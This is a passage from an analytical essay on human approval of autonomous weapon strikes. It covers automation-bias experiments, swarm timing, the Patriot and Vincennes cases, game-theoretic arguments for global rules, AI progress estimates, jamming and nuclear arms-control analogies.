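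| One operator, all 18 at once | 1 | 60 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

Group approval saves time pressing buttons, but the operator still has to look at 18 pictures. Grouping also makes a mistake harder to correct. If five targets in a group are tanks and the sixth looks like a tractor, an operator who can only accept or reject the whole group has to reject the five tanks to spare the tractor.

Suppose the software identifies 95% of targets correctly and its mistakes are independent. On average, about one of the 18 targets is wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or roughly 60%. The operator's job in that minute is to spot any wrong targets among the 18 pictures.

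Three seconds may be plenty to identify a warship alone on the open sea, but it is far too short to work out whether a van outside a house belongs to soldiers or to a plumber. The operator's control also depends heavily on what the drones do when the minute is over. The operator can take longer if drones that have had no answer keep circling, but the human is no longer in the loop if they attack unless someone objects. Rheinmetall's promises about the FV-014 imply that the drones would wait.

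### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The two American researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants first made their own identification, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

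How much people relied on the algorithm depended on what they knew about AI. Those with the least experience of AI trusted it slightly too little. People with a little experience trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make soldiers' judgement worse.

The participants were members of the public, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. They scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to accept mistaken advice from the machine, according to Defense One (2026).

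This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove military training was the cause. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, and many people got used to chatbots in between. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed it, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. They were also answering a questionnaire, which took a median of 12 minutes, rather than ordering attacks.

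Both experiments may underestimate the problem for a drone operator, because the participants had to form an opinion before they saw the advice. With a swarm, the software finds the target first, and the operator sees its answer together with the picture or before it. Disagreeing with a machine is probably harder if you never had a view of your own.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite of automation bias among Israeli soldiers. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. The soldiers tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would do a lot of harm to civilians or their property, according to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In what seems to be an account of the same study for the Carnegie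 Endowment (2026), the researchers write that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison offers only limited reassurance, because soldiers who trust a machine less than they trust a colleague may still approve too many of its mistakes, particularly if they trust their colleagues too much. The experiment also did not test anyone who had 18 drones waiting.

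Research outside the military helps explain why results differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. People with expertise and a stake in the task seem to check the machine more carefully.

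Two other conditions may have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn did not test whether time pressure increases reliance on machines because they consider it well established. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A good swarm would create both conditions, because the operator would be in a hurry and the software would nearly always be right.

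### The Patriot, Gaza and Iran

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile, is the clearest example of what happens when a crew relies on automation that fails. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in the automatic tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The crews, who might have caught the mistakes, also failed because they were used to relying on the automatic settings, as was standard practice in their units. The accidents are directly relevant to Skynex, whose crew can also choose between manual and automatic control.

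Humans can also make mistakes by overruling a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that leaves the final decision to a person would have allowed the attack.

In Gaza, Israel has used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets. Early press reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike that Lavender proposed. Israel's armed forces rejected the reports at the time and said that their analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the claim about seconds probably wrong. They think the important factor was how much certainty commanders required in a target's identification before allowing a strike. They mention this only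 in a footnote that relies on later press reporting, so it does not settle the dispute. If they are right, the Gaza case is more about how much doubt commanders accepted than about how quickly operators worked, since an operator can take ten minutes over a target and still approve it under a rule that tolerates too much doubt.

In the war against Iran in 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which gathers data and helps to identify targets. It reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days, and Kahn and colleagues describe it as a key part of the United States' ability to attack thousands of targets in a short time. The military responded to concerns about this in almost the same way as Papperger. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira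 and Probasco, 2026). He added that AI could shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds.

Cooper's two statements are compatible, but speed leaves people less time to decide. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output was the same, each target got one hundredth as much human working time. Much of the lost work was presumably clerical, such as moving data between systems, and losing that does no harm, but some of it may have been people noticing that something was wrong. How long anyone looked at a target in Iran and how many proposals they rejected would be better evidence of human control than any assurance, but the public accounts include neither figure.

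American policy does little to fill this gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly assume that it leaves human judgement intact.

### Making approval count

Armies can, however, design the work so that a person really does decide. Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training, which armies can improve to reduce it. Governments have accepted the idea in principle. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI that calls for training the people who use such systems, or approve their use, to resist automation bias.

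There is decent but indirect evidence that training helps. The West Point cadets did better than the public, and in the nine-country survey over-reliance levelled off among the people who knew most about AI. The training would have to be thorough, however, because people in that survey who knew only a little about AI did badly.

The Israeli experiments support the case for better interfaces. Soldiers evaluated the system's recommendations more thoughtfully when it explained them, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security. The Carnegie Endowment article reports that more detailed information also removed the difference between their trust in the software and their trust in human officers. More trust is not always an improvement, since a convincing explanation can also persuade soldiers to accept a wrong target. The experiments with aircraft suggest another design, in which operators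 record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would be slower, and neither set of experiments tested whether it reduces bias.

Limits on pace have the least direct experimental support, but the arithmetic strongly supports them. The FV-014 is well suited to such limits because it can circle while an operator decides. If it covers 100 kilometres in its 70 minutes of flight, it needs about 42 minutes to reach a target area 60 kilometres away, at the edge of its data link, which leaves 28 minutes. An operator who took the 18 reports one after another, with the other drones circling, would have about a minute and a half for each instead of 3.3 seconds. A commander could also allow more time for each report by launching fewer drones at a time or bringing in more operators.

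The drawback is that some targets will drive away or open fire before the operator gets to them. An army in battle may not accept that, especially against an enemy whose drones attack without waiting for human approval.

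## Why he wants global rules

Papperger's reason for wanting global rules is what an enemy might do. He told dpa that things would become difficult if a hostile army left the final decision to AI, and that worldwide rules were important to prevent this. With one missing step added, his remarks make an argument:

1. Military technology will improve very fast over the next ten years.
2. Some army may let AI take the final decision to attack.
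3. An army that keeps a human in the loop would then be at a disadvantage.
4. The rules must therefore apply to every army.

The third step is an addition to what he said. By "difficult" he probably meant that such an army would be hard to fight, since he spoke of a hostile army. He could also have meant that it would kill more civilians, which would be a reason for rules even if restraint were no disadvantage in battle.

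### What "exponential" would mean

Repeated doubling is the simplest case of exponential growth in the mathematical sense. An army that starts with 1,000 autonomous drones and doubles that number every year has 2,000 after one year, 32,000 after five and just over a million after ten. An army that also starts with 1,000 but adds 1,000 a year has only 11,000 after ten. The first army gets half of its million drones in the final year, so a government that waits until the number looks alarming has little time to act.

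The result depends enormously on the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(10/*d*) in ten years:

| Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 times |
| 2 years | 32 times |
| 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 7 months | about 145,000 times |
| 4 months | about 1.1 billion times |

Papperger didn't specify a quantity or a rate, so his forecast is consistent with every row of this table. The last two rows use published estimates for AI, but those estimates are not for weapons.

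### How fast AI is improving

The estimates come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. If the doubling time is getting shorter, growth is faster than exponential.

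There is also evidence of acceleration from inside a leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

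The trend in time horizons holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

It is less clear what a doubling means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings at different points on METR's scale therefore don't represent the same gain in ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate,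 the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR has begun to look at this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports, though newer models came closer to the required standard than those from a year earlier.

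None of this research tested weapons, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably matters for them. Developers can check whether software recognises a tank by comparing its output with photographs that people have labelled. Whether a strike would do too much harm to civilians is a judgement on which experienced officers can disagree. If the pattern carries over, machines will become good at finding targets well before they become good at deciding whether to attack them, which is a more specific reason for concern than fast progress in general.

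The most capable models also run in data centres, while a small drone has to carry its own computer. Small drones benefit from general progress in AI indirectly, for instance when engineers use a large model to write a drone's software or to train a smaller model that fits on board.

### From software to fielded weapons

Before an army can use drones with capable software, someone has to build, test and buy them and train soldiers to use them. Each of these steps can take longer than writing the software.

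Ukraine has moved faster than most countries. It allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a newsletter on drone warfare. That is roughly €3,300 per drone. In early 2025, its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, so the number has roughly doubled, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same types. If Ukraine kept doubling its purchases every year for ten years, it would be buying about 9 billion drones a year, more than one per person on Earth. Shortages of money, factories and parts will stop this growth much earlier.

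These figures are also weak evidence about autonomy, since they include drones that a pilot flies by hand all the way to the target. A public count of drones that can choose their own targets would be much better evidence for Papperger's forecast, but neither side in the war has an obvious reason to publish one.

Western procurement is slower. Germany placed its first order for Rheinmetall's loitering munitions about five years after the company began working on them with UVision. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline.

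Software can avoid some of these delays. An army that owns a million drones with cameras and suitable processors can give them a new ability by copying a file, so the number of autonomous weapons could rise from almost none to a million in weeks without any change in production. The processors are also fairly easy to get. Kryzhanivska reported in December that Russian autonomous systems run on widely available parts such as a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

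The first premise is therefore believable if it means that progress is fast, but there is no good public evidence that the number of autonomous weapons in service is growing exponentially. Papperger said that the technology to leave the decision to AI already exists, and an enemy could use it now. His argument for global rules therefore doesn't depend on exponential growth, although faster progress makes the rules more urgent.

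### Who already lets machines decide

Russia's army most closely matches the one Papperger described. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska. Russia began developing this technology in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites. Some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

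This does not show that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. If an officer selects a building and a drone flies itself there, the guidance is autonomous but a person chose the target. "Some designs" can select targets, but Kryzhanivska does not say that those used in the attack can. Ukrainian sources also have an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless, though they may still be right.

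Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst she cites, argues that Russia is using Ukrainian cities to test its systems. Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, although drones are more effective at night. He says daylight helps Russia calibrate the cameras that guide the drones in the last part of their flight, and that videos residents post online help it assess the damage.

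In October, Kryzhanivska also relayed a Ukrainian report of a new Russian reconnaissance drone, the Koshchei, which has AI and avoids obstacles by itself. Nothing in the report indicates that the drone is an autonomous weapon.

Ukraine uses AI-powered drones too. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes an operator testing a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The company is known for modules that steer a drone through the last few hundred metres of its flight after its pilot has marked a target. Papperger's rule would allow this because a person has chosen the target. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

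The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together, and an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin work, as DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). People may still approve each attack, but American policy does not require it. Papperger said his NATO customers did not want to hand over that decision, but the United States, which has the largest army in NATO, has kept the option open.

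China's intentions are harder to judge from public evidence. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the country displayed uncrewed aircraft and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Neither shows how autonomous its weapons would be in combat. The parade is particularly poor evidence, because a remotely controlled aircraft looks the same as an autonomous one.

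An autonomous weapon may first have been used several years ago. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish loitering munition, the Kargu-2, that was programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said its drone needs an operator to attack. The panel did not establish that the drone had selected and killed anyone by itself.

So the second premise is strong. Several armies have, or are building, most of the technology, and at least one apparently has weapons that can select and attack targets without a human. It is much less certain how often any army has attacked a person whom no human selected.

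### Jamming and speed

The third premise, that human approval is a disadvantage, depends partly on the fact that radio signals can be jammed. A remotely controlled drone sends pictures to its operator and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

Being closer to the drone helps the defender jam it, because a radio signal's strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 20 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal at the drone is 20², or 400, times as strong. The drone also flies towards the jammer and away from its operator, and trees or hills often block its signal when it descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before the attack, when the operator most needs it.

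Allies and suppliers can also cut a link. Ukrainian forces use Starshield, a military satellite service from the American company SpaceX, for some of their drones and interceptors. According to reports cited by Kryzhanivska, new speed restrictions on the service in November 2026 caused every mission that relied on it to fail after three days. A drone that needs no link would not have been affected.

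A human can stay in the loop despite jamming. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them and send signals through it that radio jammers can't block. The fibre limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break. An operator can also mark the target before the link fails and let the drone finish the attack, but the scene may change in the meantime. Autonomy is most useful against jamming when a drone has to search for moving targets beyond the reach of a fibre.

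Speed is a separate problem. A jet-powered drone at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 139 metres a second. If radar first detects it 5 kilometres away, the defenders have 36 seconds. The drone gets 1.4 kilometres closer if an officer takes 10 seconds to approve a shot, but only 14 metres closer if a computer decides in a tenth of a second.

By contrast, neither advantage matters much against a fuel depot or a bridge. Because the target doesn't move, an officer can spend days on the decision and the drone can fly there without a link. Requiring human approval is a serious disadvantage in air defence and in hunting moving targets under jamming, but hardly one in planned strikes on fixed sites.

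### Two armies and one rule

Suppose two armies each choose whether to keep human approval for every attack or to drop it. The numbers below are invented. Each pair shows army A's result, then army B's. Higher is better, counting battles, casualties and political damage together.

| Army A | Army B | If dropping approval wins battles | If dropping approval backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps approval | Keeps approval | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
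| Keeps approval | Drops approval | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Drops approval | Keeps approval | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Drops approval | Drops approval | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If dropping approval wins battles, army A should drop it whatever army B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps approval, and 1 instead of 0 if B drops it. B reasons the same way, so both get 1 when both could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone cannot solve it, because each army still gains by breaking the promise.

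If dropping approval backfires, for example because autonomous drones hit friendly troops or allies withdraw their support, an army that drops it alone gets only 2. Each army then does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual autonomy are both stable, and which one results depends on trust. If A believes that B will keep approval with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from keeping it and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from dropping it. Keeping approval is better when *p* is more than one half.

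Where autonomy backfires, a clear global rule that most armies publicly accept might be enough, because it would raise each side's confidence in the other. Where autonomy wins battles, the expected penalty for cheating must also exceed the 1 point it gains. With a 4-point penalty, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 25%, and software changes are hard to detect.

Repetition can also sustain the first arrangement. Suppose each army keeps approval until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Cheating gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If each round has a probability *q* of being followed by another, the expected loss is 2*q*/(1 − *q*), which is more than 1 when *q* is more than one third. This may partly explain why Germany and Britain never used their large stocks of poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. But an army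 about to lose a war may not expect another round, and then the threat of retaliation has little effect.

Real armies also differ. A country with few soldiers gains more from pilotless drones than one with plenty of soldiers. If autonomy helps only one of the two armies win battles, that army will drop human approval, and the other's best reply is to do the same, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Papperger's wish for rules that cover everyone makes sense because a single army outside the rules can undo the restraint of the rest.

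However, the argument fails where requiring human approval doesn't put an army at a disadvantage. If an army got 2 instead of 0 for keeping approval against an autonomous enemy, and autonomy otherwise backfired, it would do best to keep approval whatever the enemy did. Planned strikes on fixed targets come close to meeting these conditions. NATO could adopt the rule for only these strikes, without waiting for Russia or anyone else.

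### The case for letting the machine decide

Many officers and some governments would reject the rule even if everyone followed it. They argue on military grounds that requiring approval can lose battles, and that people die when their army loses.

A mass attack is the clearest example. Imagine that 60 drones, about as many as Russia sent against Kyiv in those 48 hours, cross a city's defences in the same two minutes. The defenders have four operators, each of whom needs 15 seconds to check and approve a target, so together they can approve 32 shots. Even if every shot hits, 28 drones get through. With two more operators, 12 would still get through. Four automatic guns that each needed 4 seconds per target could fire at 120 targets in that time. Requiring approval in this case would lead to the deaths of some of the civilians the rule is meant to protect.

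Supporters of autonomous weapons also make a humanitarian argument about attacks on the ground. Russia told the CCW's parties in September that such weapons could significantly reduce harm under humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia has an interest in avoiding restrictions, and its strikes on Ukrainian cities make it an unconvincing advocate. Others have made the argument more carefully. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement behind a door because he could be killed if he waits. A robot's makers can program it to wait because it has no life to lose. It also doesn't get tired or want revenge.

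Suppose, using invented numbers, that people wrongly attack civilians in 4% of strikes and a machine does so in 1%. Over 10,000 strikes, people would make 400 such mistakes and the machine would make 100. An army that insisted on people deciding would then be choosing 300 more mistaken attacks for the sake of a principle. The crew of the Vincennes made this kind of mistake when it took an airliner for an attacking fighter, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

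An autonomous drone may also replace something worse than a careful operator with a good picture. If jamming keeps operators from using guided drones, a commander may order artillery to fire dozens of shells into a village instead. Although a human approves that attack too, a drone that searched the same village for one type of rocket launcher might kill far fewer people, even with a fairly high error rate. Autonomy can also save soldiers' lives, since drone operators near the front are valuable targets.

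This is a serious argument, and it is nearly decisive for air defence. But for attacks on the ground, it depends on machines being as reliable as their supporters expect.

### Failures, escalation and responsibility

The comparison between 400 and 100 mistakes leaves out a third option, in which the machine proposes a target and a person can only accept or reject it. If the machine would be wrong in 100 of 10,000 strikes and the operator catches half of its mistakes, 50 remain. An operator who catches none leaves 100, the same as the machine alone, because a person who can only veto cannot add mistaken attacks. The Vincennes crew could add one because it was free to act on its own misreading of the system's data. A veto delays strikes and loses some lawful targets, so it answers the humanitarian argument much better than the military one. It also needs a working communications link, and it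 does not help the commander who would otherwise use artillery.

Drones running the same software may also all make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers make different mistakes at different times. An average error rate doesn't show this risk. Suppose each of 1,000 drones carries out one attack. If each has an independent 1% chance of error, about 10 attacks go wrong. If instead there is a 1% chance that some unexpected condition confuses them all, the average is still 10, but either no attacks go wrong or all 1,000 do. That condition might be a new model of farm trailer with an outline like a rocket launcher's. A commander could notice one soldier's repeated bad decisions and relieve him, but might not have time to recall a swarm of drones.

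Tests before use reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because an enemy will look for conditions that confuse the software, just as soldiers have long used decoys and camouflage. In war, the cameras also pick up smoke, damaged buildings and improvised vehicles that were not in the training pictures. The best data come from combat, and if Luzghin is right about Kyiv, collecting them is harming civilians.

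Escalation is a danger between armed forces that are not yet at war. For example, two navies with automatic defences might face each other in a narrow strait. A faulty sensor on one ship registers a turning drone as an attack, and the ship fires. The other side's system correctly detects the shot and fires back. Within seconds both sides have suffered losses, and their governments have to explain to the public why they should not retaliate.

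Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to push the main American share index down by about 9% within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading in a key contract for five seconds. An exchange can halt everyone who trades on it, but no one can halt two opposing armies, so the pause has to come from people inside each of them. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov provided such a pause in 1983, when he correctly judged that a warning system's report of five American missiles was false.

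This reply is weaker in a war like the one in Ukraine, where both armies already attack each other every day and one more drone strike is unlikely to widen the conflict. It also cannot justify a delay that lets a real missile hit a ship. It is strongest in a crisis, when a few minutes of doubt do little harm and a mistake could start a war.

The last reply concerns blame. States in the CCW's expert group agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). This principle is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Criminal courts generally convict someone of a war crime only if that person meant to commit it or knew what would happen. An officer who sends a tested drone to attack tanks neither intends nor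 knows that it will destroy a school bus. The programmers did not choose the bus either, and may have finished their work years before. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it can be unfair to blame any of these people and pointless to punish the machine.

If a person has to approve each attack, investigators can later question whoever saw the picture and gave approval. That is valuable, but blaming that person can be unfair if they had three seconds and no realistic chance to notice the mistake. Human control also doesn't guarantee that anyone is held responsible for a disaster. The United States paid compensation for the airliner the Vincennes shot down but never prosecuted the ship's captain. States could narrow this gap in accountability by holding commanders responsible for any autonomous weapon they launch without knowing how it behaves in that place, whether or not a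 person must also approve each attack.

These replies are much stronger for attacks on people than for defence against unmanned objects. If a gun destroys a drone by mistake, the loss is usually small, although falling debris can hurt someone. Autonomy also gives the greatest military advantage in this kind of defence. A worldwide rule that exempted it would remove one of an army's best reasons to break the rule, while still protecting the people whom ground attacks put at risk.

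## What the rules on nuclear weapons do

Papperger wanted rules like those on nuclear weapons, "where you simply say, here are the limits". Since the 1960s governments have set limits on six quite different things:

| What the rule limits | Main agreement | How others check |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Inspections of nuclear material |
| Nuclear material | Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency | Measurements, seals, cameras and visits |
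| Test explosions | Test-ban treaties of 1963 and 1996 | Sensors around the world |
| Numbers of weapons | New START, 2010, expired in 2026 | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |
| Everything, from development to use | Ban treaty, 2017 | Inspections of nuclear material |
| Who may order a launch | Political statements only | No outside check |

Only the last row is about who decides to fire, which was Papperger's subject, and it is the only one without a treaty.

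### Who may have nuclear weapons

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and they did not have to give up their weapons on joining. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

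Nearly every country has accepted this bargain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb in 2006. The 191 still include North Korea, because the parties have never agreed on whether it left lawfully. Any party may leave at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

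Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, calls the treaty's record on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons impressive by historical standards.

The treaty does not fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many of its parties never had the money or the wish to build a bomb, and others, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American protection. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991, largely because the threats it had feared were fading. Still, the treaty probably did help in the way the example of the two armies suggests, because a government that can trust its neighbour not to build a bomb has less reason to build one.

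The promise to disarm has been kept much less well. It sets no deadline and no target for warhead numbers. The world's stockpile did fall from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to a little over 12,000, but mostly because Washington and Moscow retired weapons after the Cold War, partly under agreements with each other.

### What the inspectors count

Outsiders can check a promise not to build a bomb because a bomb needs material that is rare and hard to make. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a special plant has to separate it from the used fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share. The NPT requires parties without nuclear weapons to declare all such material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let the agency's inspectors verify the declarations.

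The IAEA calls the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb a "significant quantity". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The 25 kg counts only the uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium depends on the enrichment. A significant quantity weighs about 28 kg at 90% enrichment, the level usually associated with weapons, about 42 kg at 60%, and 125 kg at 20%.

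Inspectors check a plant's nuclear material much as auditors check accounts. For a given period, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what is still there. The result should be zero, but no plant can measure its material perfectly. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing was stolen. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and frequent visits. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month.

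This kind of accounting cannot find a plant that a government has never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, but countries can choose whether to sign it. The five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they offer, and nobody inspects their warheads under the NPT.

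The system is better at detecting cheating than at stopping it. In 1992, 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, IAEA samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but it can report such a case to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

Iran is the most urgent case. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. In February 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the most important sites, according to *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament. In May the United States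 accused Iran of refusing the agency access and information. Iran replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked it. Inspections depend on the inspected country's cooperation, and bombing inspected sites gives its government a reason to stop cooperating.

### Test explosions

Countries test nuclear bombs to find out whether a design works, so a ban on testing makes it harder to develop new types. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permits them underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. It cannot do so until 44 named countries with nuclear technology ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

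Even so, nearly every country behaves as if the ban were in force. Governments set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, about 40 a year. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, with fewer than 20 explosions in 30 years. One likely reason is self-interest. The countries with the most testing experience can check their designs with computers and old test data, and they would rather their rivals did not catch up.

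The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors for shock waves and radioactive particles. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Disputes over smaller events are hard to settle. On 22 June 2020 the sensors recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site at Lop Nur. In February 2026 American officials said that China had tested a bomb that day and hidden it by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. According to the Arms Control Association, Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, replied that the events were far too small for these data alone to show their cause. On-site inspectors might find the cause, but the treaty allows inspections only once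 it is in force.

President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". China says it still honours its own moratorium. In October its envoy told the UN General Assembly that nobody could challenge the consensus against testing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). The ban has lasted 30 years without legal force, but a single large American or Chinese test could end it.

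### Numbers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, comes closest to "clear limits" in the plain sense. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, explains in *The Aftermath* (2026) that the 800-launcher limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers that it could quickly load.

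The treaty did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. It also bound only two of the nine nuclear-armed countries, though these two own most of the world's warheads.

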